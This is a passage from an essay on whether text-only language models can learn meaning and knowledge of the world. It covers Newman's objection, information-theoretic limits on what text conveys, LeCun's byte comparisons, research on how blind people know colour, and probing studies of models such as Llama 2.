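Three of these are rings, and four are stars, in which one thing is linked to each of the others and there are no more links. All 64 exist among any four things. "Some relation links them in a ring" and "some relation links them in a star" are therefore both true of any four things, although they sounded like rival hypotheses. The thinker's belief is true, but it excludes only worlds with the wrong number of things.

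Newman argued that even if a list of pairs isn't a real relation, we can easily find a real one that matches the list. Suppose we name one thing with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links the first thing to each of the others, forming a star. This relation is trivial, but a thinker who knows only which things a relation links can't tell trivial relations from important ones.

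Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, apply the objection to whole scientific theories. Let T(O, mass, charge) be a theory that connects mass and charge to the observations O. Someone who knows only structure has to replace the two theoretical words with variables:

There are some X and Y such that T(O, X, Y)

If the theory is consistent and its predictions about observations are correct, this statement is true as long as the world contains the right number of things. Any two theories that predict the same observations would then be equally true, however different their accounts of what lies behind those observations. Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his claim to know only structure was "either false or trivial". He added that he had never meant it, because he had always assumed that perceptions and outside events are connected in space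 and time. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed letter is missing a "not", which would change our reading of how Russell understood the challenge.

Votsis (2003) gives one of several structuralist answers in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, arguing that a claim can be informative even if mathematics alone could produce the same result. Anyone can work out that 133 plus 123 is 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and gets 256 has learned something about the piles. Likewise, set theory supplies every possible structure, and we learn from observation which of them to ascribe to the world. This is true, but the new information in his example comes from observation, which is unavailable to a mind without senses.

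*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two ways of understanding what a structuralist knows. If every non-logical word is replaced by a variable, the structuralist knows only how many objects there are. But someone who knows the structure of specific relations, and is ignorant only of which objects stand in them, knows a great deal. To know this, the person must somehow have those relations in mind.

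This is close to Newman's own remedy. He thought Russell could say something substantial about the world by allowing that we directly understand one relation, which Newman called "causal proximity", and know the structure of events with respect to it. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, similarly keeps words such as "cause", "law" and "natural property" in his structural descriptions. With "cause" included, the description of the four things no longer fits every set of four things. "A change in each of them causes a change in the next, round in a ring" is false of four spoons in a drawer. The pure thinker's hypothesis about quantities q, r and s also avoids the objection, because the thinker supposes that a law relates them, not just that some relation does.

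The drawback is that the thinker's knowledge is no longer purely structural in Russell's sense, and the thinker must understand causation without having perceived it. Chalmers thinks it could. Newman thought that people presumably first learn what proximity is from perceptions that occur close together, but a pure thinker has no such perceptions. It might learn about causes by noticing how one of its thoughts leads to another, but if it can't introspect either, the concept would have to be innate. The claim that a pure thinker could understand causation is therefore the least secure part of Chalmers's case, though his claim about arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

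Language models are less exposed to the objection than pure thinkers. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares models' representations with brain scans, replies that a match in structure is far from trivial once we restrict which relations count. In a network, the relevant relation might be how close two vectors are, which, unlike an arbitrary list of pairs, affects what the network does next. The texts that a text-only system receives also count as observations in Demopoulos and Friedman's sense. If all the system could say about the subway was that some things stand in some relations that fit those texts, it would have learned almost nothing about New York. But if it can think that a particular arrangement of stations caused people to write these directions, it has a hypothesis that further directions could count against.

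## Does text hold enough information to recover the world it describes?

If New York had built its subway lines differently, people would have written different directions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives us a way to measure this kind of dependence, so we can ask how much of the world even a perfect reader could recover from a text.

### Two worlds, one text

Suppose a parcel is either red or blue and arrives on either Monday or Tuesday, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the actual combination takes two bits of information, one for the colour and one for the day. The only record is a diary that gives the day but not the colour. Reading it removes one of the two bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the world W and the text T, written I(W;T), is one bit.

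Now let a model M learn about the parcel from the diary and nothing else. The data processing inequality is a theorem about any such arrangement:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

Processing a text can lose information about the world but can't add any. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be red or blue, and a diary records only "A parcel came on Monday". Training on the diary produces the same model either way, so the model can never guess the colour correctly more than half the time, however it processes the text.

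The inequality doesn't determine how large I(W;T) is. A timetable contains all of W if W is the order of the stops on a subway line, but all the text in the world contains almost none of it if W is the position of every leaf in Central Park last Tuesday. The inequality also applies to one body of text at a time. If the postman later writes that he delivered something blue, the two worlds no longer produce the same text. An indirect clue, such as a note that the shop with the red boxes was closed that week, would also distinguish them. So the inequality rules out learning a difference that left no trace in what people wrote, but it doesn't show that any particular difference must stay out of the text.

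It also allows a reader to discover something none of the writers knew. If one doctor records who fell ill and another records which well each family used, a reader of both could find the source of the disease. In information theory, the two records together already contain that finding, just as axioms contain a theorem. A model's training text comes from a great many people, so what it could learn is limited by what all of them observed, which is far more than any one of them did.

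The same inequality applies to people, with the senses in place of the text. A limit on information also doesn't necessarily limit what words refer to. If texts about "water" were identical on Earth and Twin Earth, a model trained on them would have no way to distinguish the two planets, but externalists would still say that its word "water" referred to the local liquid.

### Learning what code means from its tests

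The hard question is therefore what information text contains, and Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on Java raised it in a form that can be studied mathematically. A programmer who includes a test stating that x equals 3 normally expects it to pass, so the test is a clue to the value of x. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether enough such clues would let a system work out the meaning of every expression in a language.

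They gave the learner more help than any collection of code could. It can consult an assertion oracle, which answers truthfully whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The double brackets mean "the value of". The context is the program text before and after the expression. The learner uses the oracle to turn each expression into a representation, such as a number. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If a single pair of such programs succeeds for every language in a class, the class can be emulated.

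Merrill and colleagues' positive result applies to strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to check whether each one equals 2+6. It stops at the first that does, which is "8", and uses that string's position in the list as its representation of 2+6. The search always ends, because the list includes "2+6" itself. Given 5+3, the learner also stops at "8", so it produces the same representation. Two expressions therefore get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

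This illustrates structural access. The learner ends up knowing every equality in the language, but nothing in the procedure connects "8" with eight of anything. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists in picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system can't have it. They tested Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system could not even behave as if it understood.

Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent, because a variable such as x can have different values in different programs. To show the problem this causes, the paper constructs a family of languages called LEQ. Each language consists of short Python programs that define a function, leq(), which returns whether n is less than M. The number n is written out and differs from program to program. M is the same throughout a language, but no program reveals its value, which may be infinite.

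Suppose the learner asks whether leq() equals True when n is 3, 10 and 500, and the oracle answers yes each time. M could be infinite, in which case leq() is always true, or it could be 501. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representations, and the second program must give the same verdict when n is 501. That verdict is wrong for one of the two languages. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number the learner tried. No finite number of queries is enough, so LEQ can't be emulated.

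The proof is correct, but the obstacle has little to do with text. A robot that ran these programs and saw "True" on the screen for 3, 10 and 500 couldn't tell whether M is 501 or infinite either, because nobody can establish a claim about infinitely many cases by checking only some of them. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a known maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty queries for a maximum of a million. The result also depends on allowing no mistakes, and they mention a definition that tolerates errors as a topic for later work.

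They also say they prove nothing about natural language. In their model, what an expression stands for depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "that dog" stands for in English depends on which dog is there. They expect such complications to make learning harder, and think a similar impossibility result probably holds for English.

An appendix deals with the further complication that a corpus has many authors who disagree. Suppose the oracle counts two sentences as equivalent if at least one author would treat them as both true or both false. If one author rejects both sentences, the oracle gives the same answer whether a second author rejects both or accepts one of them. Even infinitely many queries therefore wouldn't settle whether anyone believes that sentence. A real corpus is more helpful than this oracle in one respect, since it usually shows which sentences came from the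 same document.

### What follows from what people choose to say

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) gave a more optimistic answer to two of the same questions, what text contains and how to get it out, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They studied entailment instead of equality. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round. They imagined a language model that has learned the exact probability of every text, and asked whether these probabilities alone are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

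Their simplest case involves speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of speaker, with no cats, one cat and two cats, and three things anyone might say: "I like animals", which is true of them all, "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Only the third kind of speaker ever says "I have two cats", and each of the three sentences then has a probability of 1/3. The probability of a text in which "I have two cats" comes first and "I have a cat" second is

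1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

and the probability of "I have two cats" twice in a row is also 1/27. In the other direction the two numbers differ. "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" again has a probability of 1/27, but "I have a cat" said twice has a probability of 13/108, because people with one cat say it too. Merrill and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when they are as likely to say y after x as to repeat x. Somebody who knew only the probabilities, and had no idea what a cat was, could read off the entailments.

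Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The paper therefore adds speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, roughly that one should be informative and brief. These speakers avoid telling listeners what they already know. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and $ marks the end of a text. In words, y is as redundant after x as it would be after y itself.

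Most sentences are rare, so testing whether one entails another by counting how often they occur is difficult in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that this would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for sentences of four words, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words. A model that generalises can do better than counting. In a toy language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, even a simple model, which predicted each utterance from the previous two, separated entailed from non-entailed pairs more clearly than raw frequencies did.

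They also prove a much broader result. Any relation between the meanings of sentences is reflected in the probabilities, provided that whenever two sets of meanings differ, some text is more likely under one than under the other. This is the parcel example in reverse. An ideal reader can find a difference in meaning if and only if it affects what people write. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding it, though, and there may be no algorithm that can.

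In 2022, Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models were good enough for their test to work on natural language. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried it on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs labelled by people. The models' probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and better language models generally did so more accurately. But the pattern on these collections was the opposite of what the theory predicted. People should rarely state what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be less likely than others, yet the models gave them higher probabilities.

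The reason seems to be that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles suggest. One reviewer of a bar complained of a lemon in the beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." The researchers searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia and found that between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them. A speaker who always avoided redundancy should produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. Many of the examples repeated a point for emphasis, and others were summaries or the conclusions of arguments. The researchers suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so people tend to state both. This could explain the reversal, but it doesn't yet explain why sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original theory.

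The formula was wrong about people, but the more general idea held up. The meanings of sentences affect which ones people put together, and a model that learns to predict text picks up some of that effect. It is less clear how much a model can learn this way about the world beyond language. The speakers in these proofs say what they believe, which may be false. If everybody shares a false belief, the probabilities may contain no sign that it is false. It is also possible to know that having two cats entails having a cat without knowing whether anybody has one.

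### Can a reader recover what a speaker meant?

Bender and Koller defined meaning by what speakers intend, and people often leave much of that unsaid. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) calculate how much of the intended meaning can be recovered from the words. In their model, a speaker in context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. A listener who shares the context works out what the speaker meant. A system that receives only U forms a representation of it, Z, and a decoder then estimates M from Z. The model treats one utterance at a time and allows no clarifying questions.

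Since Z is computed from U alone, the data processing inequality implies that it can't contain more information about M than U does. Cheng and Cotterell combine this with Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns uncertainty into a minimum rate of error. If the number of possible meanings is |M|, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

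Here H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains after reading the utterance, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

Suppose a guest at dinner says "Could you pass that?" and equally often means the salt, the pepper or the butter. Three equally likely meanings leave log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. If p is one third, H₂(p) is about 0.918, and the right-hand side is 1 − (1.585 − 0.918)/1, which is also one third. A reader of the bare sentence can't do better than guess. Someone at the table does better because they can see where the guest is looking. Cheng and Cotterell split the uncertainty accordingly:

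H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who was there, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would have removed. Another theorem covers meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, where the decoder only has to get within a certain distance of the correct meaning.

The evidence came from artificial languages and two natural tasks. The first task used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out. About a fifth of 904,996 lines of television subtitles had a missing pronoun, and the system had to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. The theorem limited accuracy to about 94%. Reading off the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" otherwise got 85% right, and neither text-only nor vision-language models did much better. In the second task, people described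 one of three coloured squares so that a partner could pick it out. For one level of precision the limit was 70%, and all six models stayed below it.

These experiments can't confirm the theorem, which is true whatever models do. If a model beat the ceiling, that would mean the ceiling had been estimated wrongly. The experiments do show how ambiguous some ordinary utterances are out of context. The colour estimate is the less reliable one, because it comes from a classifier that uses a language model's own features. A better method of interpreting the descriptions might find more information in them, which would raise the estimated ceiling.

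The theorem applies to any representation of the utterance, so training on more text, feedback from human raters or images can't raise the limit. Three of the six models tested could process images, but they received only the words. A human who found "Could you pass that?" on a scrap of paper would face the same limit.

But this limit isn't specific to text-only models, because it depends on what a system receives when it interprets an utterance, not on what it learned from. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a model that reads the whole conversation has some of that context in written form. If the guest had just complained that the potatoes needed salt, the model would no longer have to guess among three meanings. Cheng and Cotterell leave for later work the effect of added context, such as the instructions that developers place before a conversation,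 and they don't discuss tools that could look something up.

They also remark that a system can't learn what it can't represent. That is true of what a speaker meant by "that" on a particular evening, but a model that answers "the salt, the pepper or the butter, depending on what the speaker is pointing at" has learned what the word means. The paper's title describes a limit on learning a language, but the theorem only limits guessing what someone meant by an isolated piece of it.

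### A proof with its conclusion in the definitions

In *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, Liu (2025) makes the broader claim that no closed formal system can give its own symbols meaning. Liu draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable.

Liu describes a language by its symbols, a function that maps each symbol to the symbols used to define it, and a grounding set G of symbols that get their meaning from outside the language. A symbol is groundable if following its chain of definitions leads to a member of G. A system is purely symbolic if G is empty.

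It follows that nothing in a purely symbolic system is groundable, since no chain can lead to a member of an empty set, as Liu says in the first line of the proof. The rest of the proof constructs a sentence that in effect states its own ungroundability. The system can prove this sentence, and Liu treats this as a breakdown because a consistent system shouldn't prove something that is meaningless by its own definitions. But by the same definitions, "1 + 1 = 2" is also ungroundable in that system, and the system can prove it. Since every sentence in the system is ungroundable, proving an ungroundable sentence is not a contradiction. The system could even decide groundability correctly for every sentence by always returning "no".

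In the next stage of the argument, Liu gives the system a finite, fixed set of grounded symbols and constructs a similar sentence. Liu argues that if this sentence were groundable, the system would prove its negation and so be inconsistent. That doesn't follow, because the sentence would then be false, and a consistent system can prove the negation of a false sentence. To be inconsistent, the system would have to prove the sentence as well. The later stages, where Liu concludes that grounding can't be algorithmic, depend on this one.

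The definition of groundability is also very loose. If "water" were the only grounded word in the seven-word dictionary, Liu's rule would make "steam" groundable because its definition contains "water", even though the learner would not know what "hot" means.

Liu's argument does support one point, that reasoning can't supply new information from outside, but the data processing inequality already establishes this without self-referential sentences. Externalists and their critics disagree about whether a language model is a purely symbolic system in Liu's sense. An externalist would say that the word "Peano" is connected to Peano in a way that no list of definitions records. Setting G to be empty assumes that externalists are wrong about this, so the theorem can't be used to show that they are wrong.

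### The child and the library

None of these proofs estimates how much the world's text actually contains. LeCun's best-known argument for training on video does attempt a comparison, by counting bytes. In a seminar at New York University, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, estimated that a large language model learns from 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A child of four has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about one byte a second each:

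30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 115 terabytes

He concluded on his slide that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. The arithmetic is right, but the margin is small and the inputs are rough. LeCun (2024) had used quite different inputs in a talk at Harvard eighteen months earlier.

| | Talk in March 2024 | Talk in September 2025 |
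|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes |
| Rate for each nerve fibre | 10 bytes a second | 1 byte a second |
| A child's vision in four years | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

The child's lead fell from a factor of 58 to a factor of 1.3, mostly because LeCun lowered his estimate for the nerve fibres, but his conclusion didn't change. In *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a November 2026 news report, he puts the amount of text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly everything publicly available on the internet, and says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. If only the number of bytes mattered, a company could overtake the child by doubling its training text, and LeCun clearly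 doesn't think that would be enough. His argument must therefore depend on what the bytes contain.

A common reply is that vision is highly redundant. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives about 120 million bytes and learns little that the first second didn't show. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun accepts the redundancy but says that visual data is dense with information about how the world works. He has a point, because some redundancy is useful to a learner. If every frame were unrelated to the last, there would be no regularity to learn. A ball's position, for example, can largely be predicted from where it was a moment ago, and a system that learns to predict it has learned something about motion.

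Still, redundancy makes a byte count a poor guide, as LeCun's own research helps explain. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he says that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and that a good system should discard it. He compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. On this view, the child's brain should discard most of the 115 terabytes, and the byte count doesn't measure how much would remain.

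Text is also redundant. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries at least about 0.4 nats of information per character, a figure Merrill and colleagues use in their study of redundancy. That is about 0.58 bits, while a character normally takes up eight bits of storage. At that rate, 90 terabytes of English would compress to about 6.5. The visual signal would also compress, by an amount that depends on which details one is willing to lose.

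Even compressed bytes aren't all equally useful. "The Earth goes round the Sun" is 28 characters long, and a child could watch the sky for four years without finding it out. But a few seconds of watching someone tie a shoelace may teach more than several pages of instructions. In the inequality, I(W;T) depends on the choice of W. Text contains a lot of information about astronomy and history but less about how a particular knot slips, so no single total can determine whether it contains enough.

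Lex Fridman put an objection of this kind to LeCun in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman suggested that language is already compressed and might hold enough accumulated wisdom to build a model of the physical world. LeCun answered that language only approximately represents what people perceive and imagine. He said people don't use words when they picture a water bottle turning through 90 degrees. He thought it very unlikely that a system could build a model of the world by predicting words, because "there's just not enough information there". He also allowed that an intelligent system could get its grounding from a simulated world instead of the physical one, so his objection is to how little structure text carries, not to a lack of contact with real things.

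That makes it a claim about the size of I(W;T) for everyday physics, which people can test. His prediction about the pushed table has already failed such a test. His byte count also raises a problem, because a child born blind receives none of the 115 terabytes. If people's grasp of the physical world came from the quantity of visual data, she should understand far less than a sighted child about how objects move, fall and fit together.

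## What do people born blind and text-only models know about the sensory world?

People born blind can use stairs, cups and doors, so nobody needs 115 terabytes of visual data to learn how solid objects behave. But they can touch objects, drop them and listen to them, which a text-only model can't do. Colour is a clearer test of what language can teach, because only sight detects it. Someone born blind has to learn about colour from what other people say and what she can work out herself.

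### Colour without sight

Even young blind children understand that physical objects have colours, that thoughts don't, and that only eyes can detect colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reviews such evidence against John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that no amount of explanation would let a blind person understand colour. Locke thought that someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to describe how they feel.

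Since the 1970s, psychologists have also given blind adults the names of colours and asked how alike the colours are. The adults generally judge that red is like orange and unlike blue or green. Trott notes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that their judgements often correlate well with sighted people's, although they vary more from person to person. In 1992, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper reported a similar result for people with red-green colour blindness, whose judgements of colour names were closer to the usual circle of hues than their judgements of the colours themselves.

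But blind people may know an object's colour and make little use of it. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which blind and sighted people judged how similar common objects were. The two groups' answers had a correlation above 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement, but the blind participants were less likely to take colour into account, even those who knew that bananas are yellow.

### What a polar bear looks like

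Kim and colleagues tested 20 people blind from birth and two sighted groups, of 20 and 35, on the appearance of animals. Participants ranked animals by size and by height, using cards with the animals' names in print or Braille. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

The average size and height orders were nearly identical for blind and sighted people. Individual blind participants made fewer distinctions, and their size rankings agreed with a sighted reference group's about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. The sorting tasks gave a more surprising result:

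| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' piles | How consistently sighted people described their piles (1 = always the same word) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest of the three to put into words. This suggests that they did not learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer appearance from what kind of thing an animal is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. The blind participants gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This method fails for colour, since polar bears, pandas and grizzly bears are all bears but differ in colour. Sighted participants made separate piles for white, pink, black and grey animals, but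 the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

Another possible explanation is that the blind participants remembered descriptions well but had not heard many. The last column shows how consistently sighted people name a colour when asked to describe a pile, not how often they mention it in ordinary conversation, where people rarely tell each other that polar bears are white.

Trott describes a later experiment by Judy Kim and others that fits the inference account better. They asked blind and sighted people what colour various objects usually are, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Sighted people agreed more about the usual colours, but the two groups did equally well on the second question. Both said that two fire trucks would probably match and two pairs of trousers might not. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black, to absorb heat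 in the cold. They were wrong about the fur, but the skin under it is black.

Touch can make up for missing sight when it detects the same feature. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls features such as size and shape "remappable" for this reason. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025), 17 people who went blind early in life and 17 sighted people rated how strongly people in general experience 100 things through each sense, from 0 to 5. The researchers did not ask participants about their own experience because they expected blind participants to answer 0 for sight. The sight ratings did not differ reliably, at 4.09 for the blind group and 4.36 for the sighted group, and therefore show that blind people know how much others rely on sight. For touch, the blind group's average was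 3.35 and the sighted group's was 2.74.

Finer details depend more on a person's own experience. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted participants mimed about equally often for things they could handle, but the blind participants produced fewer gestures for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle. They also listed fewer perceptual features of animals.

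### Two stores of colour knowledge in the brain

In 2020, Xiaoying Wang and colleagues used brain imaging to compare knowledge of object colours in sighted people and people born blind. A region in the left temporal lobe supported this knowledge in both groups, while some other regions did so only in sighted people. They concluded that the brain has at least two forms of knowledge about objects, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning. A sighted person has both kinds of knowledge about a strawberry's colour, while a person born blind has only the kind derived from language and reasoning.

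This helps explain how blind and sighted people could give the same answer for different reasons. It doesn't show that a sighted person's extra store contains facts that language can't convey, because the same fact could be in two places, as a telephone number can be in both someone's memory and a notebook.

The brain can organise some knowledge about appearance without visual experience. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind have brain areas specialised for living things, although their judgements of how similar two birds are differ noticeably from sighted people's. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the part of the brain that normally processes vision responds to language in people born blind, which may help them understand complicated sentences. So they may learn more from what they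 hear than a sighted person would with their eyes closed.

### Molyneux's question and Helen Keller

In 1688, the Irish writer William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which by looking if he suddenly gained sight. Both men thought he could not. Richard Held and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had surgery for blindness present from birth. Within two days of the operation, each patient examined a shape made of toy blocks and then had to pick it out from a pair.

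The patients were right 98% of the time when they used touch for both the first shape and the pair. They were right 92% of the time when they used sight for both, so they could see well enough to tell the shapes apart. When they felt the first shape and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, not reliably better than guessing. Held and colleagues later retested three of the patients, who had improved a great deal, one of them within about five days.

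The result favours Locke, although the philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may not yet have seen the blocks as solid shapes. They could have matched one view to another by comparing flat patterns, without seeing a solid shape they could compare with the one they had felt. On either reading, knowing a shape through one sense did not let them recognise it immediately through another. But they improved rapidly, which suggests that a person who knows shapes by touch has little left to learn before she can recognise them by sight.

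Helen Keller had other senses, as Chalmers notes, though being both deaf and blind can make her seem a better comparison for a text-only model than these patients. She also lost her sight and hearing only at nineteen months, after she had begun to learn about the world and even to speak. In her famous account of learning what words are for, her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. If anything, she learned this word through direct grounding. Her later books show how much a person can learn through touch and language together, but not what she could have learned from language alone.

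### What earlier models picked up from text

Unlike people born blind, text-only models have no other senses to learn from. The experiments described here, from 2021 to 2023, used models that are now obsolete, but they were the first to show that such models had learned a good deal of sensory structure.

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether models trained on text arrange colour words the way people perceive colours. They used a standard colour space, in which the distance between two points approximates how different the colours look. The distances between the models' representations of colour words matched this space significantly better than chance, with a closer match for warm colours than for cool ones. The models learned only from text, so they must have got this structure from how people use the words.

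Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect such structure to something new. They gave the model small grids written as text, with examples of which position counts as "left", then asked it to apply a related word, such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numerical codes computers use for them. Smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 could extend a few examples to words the examples didn't cover.

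A web page might contain colour names next to their codes, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the grids and the colour space. This changed all the individual answers but kept the relations among them. A model that had only memorised the usual codes would fail, but one that had learned how the colours are related could use the examples to work out the rotation. The largest version of GPT-3 still solved many of these problems. This suggests that a system with the right structure may need only a few examples to connect that structure to new symbols, though the symbols in this experiment were also text.

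### Reading a map out of a network

Other researchers look for such structure directly in a network's internal states. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to predict a fact from the numbers inside the network. Suppose that a network represents each city by just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that the following probe predicts latitude:

latitude = 10x₁ − 5x₂ + 40

A probe is a formula that estimates a fact, such as a city's latitude, from the numbers a network uses to represent the city's name. Suppose a probe multiplies the first number by 10, subtracts 5 times the second, and adds 40. If the numbers for Oslo are 3 and 2, the probe gives 30 − 10 + 40 = 60 degrees north. If the numbers for Cairo are 0 and 2, it gives 30 degrees north. Both are right. Real networks use thousands of numbers for each word. Researchers choose the multipliers that work best for some cities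 and then test the formula on others. If it gives the right latitudes for those cities too, the network's states contain information about latitude in a simple form.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) probed Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta, and recovered the latitude and longitude of places around the world, as well as the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines. For the largest model, a linear probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in where places are, but it did much worse within New York City. The model had learned something like a map, though a distorted one. When the researchers left out a whole country while fitting the probe, it tended to put that country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance.

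A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Similarly, a thermometer on the outside of a computer might reveal how hard the machine was working, even if none of its programs used the temperature. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes accordingly. When they altered Othello-GPT's record of the board, its predicted moves changed too.

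A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Kenneth Li and colleagues first looked for the board position in Othello-GPT with linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. These were wrong more than 20% of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network but about 26% of the time on an untrained one, so training had produced the information. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe worked very well if it classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had held the information in a simple form, but the first linear probes used the wrong categories.

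Probes also don't settle whether a model's internal numbers refer to anything in the world. Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the true latitudes when they fitted the formula, so the connection between Llama 2's numbers and places on Earth came from them. The probes are still good evidence of structural access.

### Comparing models with people, one word at a time

Cities and board games have structures that are easy to write down. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on a much wider range of concepts. The researchers took ratings of about 4,442 English words from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500, and gave four models almost the same instructions the raters had received. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and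 Gemini had also learned from images.

The ratings covered 18 features. Seven, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and five were about how much they experience it by moving the feet, hands, mouth, head or torso. The models' first replies were that they had no body and could not say, so the researchers instead asked what human beings experience, much as Speed and colleagues did with blind participants.

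People don't agree perfectly with one another, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as their standard. They counted the cases in which a model's agreement with individual people was not reliably lower than this:

| Features | Example for "flower" | Cases in which a model reached the human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
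| Sensory | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do people experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all the successes in the last two rows. GPT-3.5 and PaLM never reached the human standard on a sensory or motor feature, but GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for how concrete or abstract each word was.

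Xu and colleagues give two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More text about what people do with their torsos, for example, would help in the first case but not the second. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model would do badly in either case.

The test also measures something narrower than knowledge of flowers. Each answer is a number rating how much people experience a flower by smelling it. A model could give the same number as people without knowing what any flower smells like, which would put it in Mary's position. It could also know a lot about the smell of roses and still use the scale badly.

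### Do images help?

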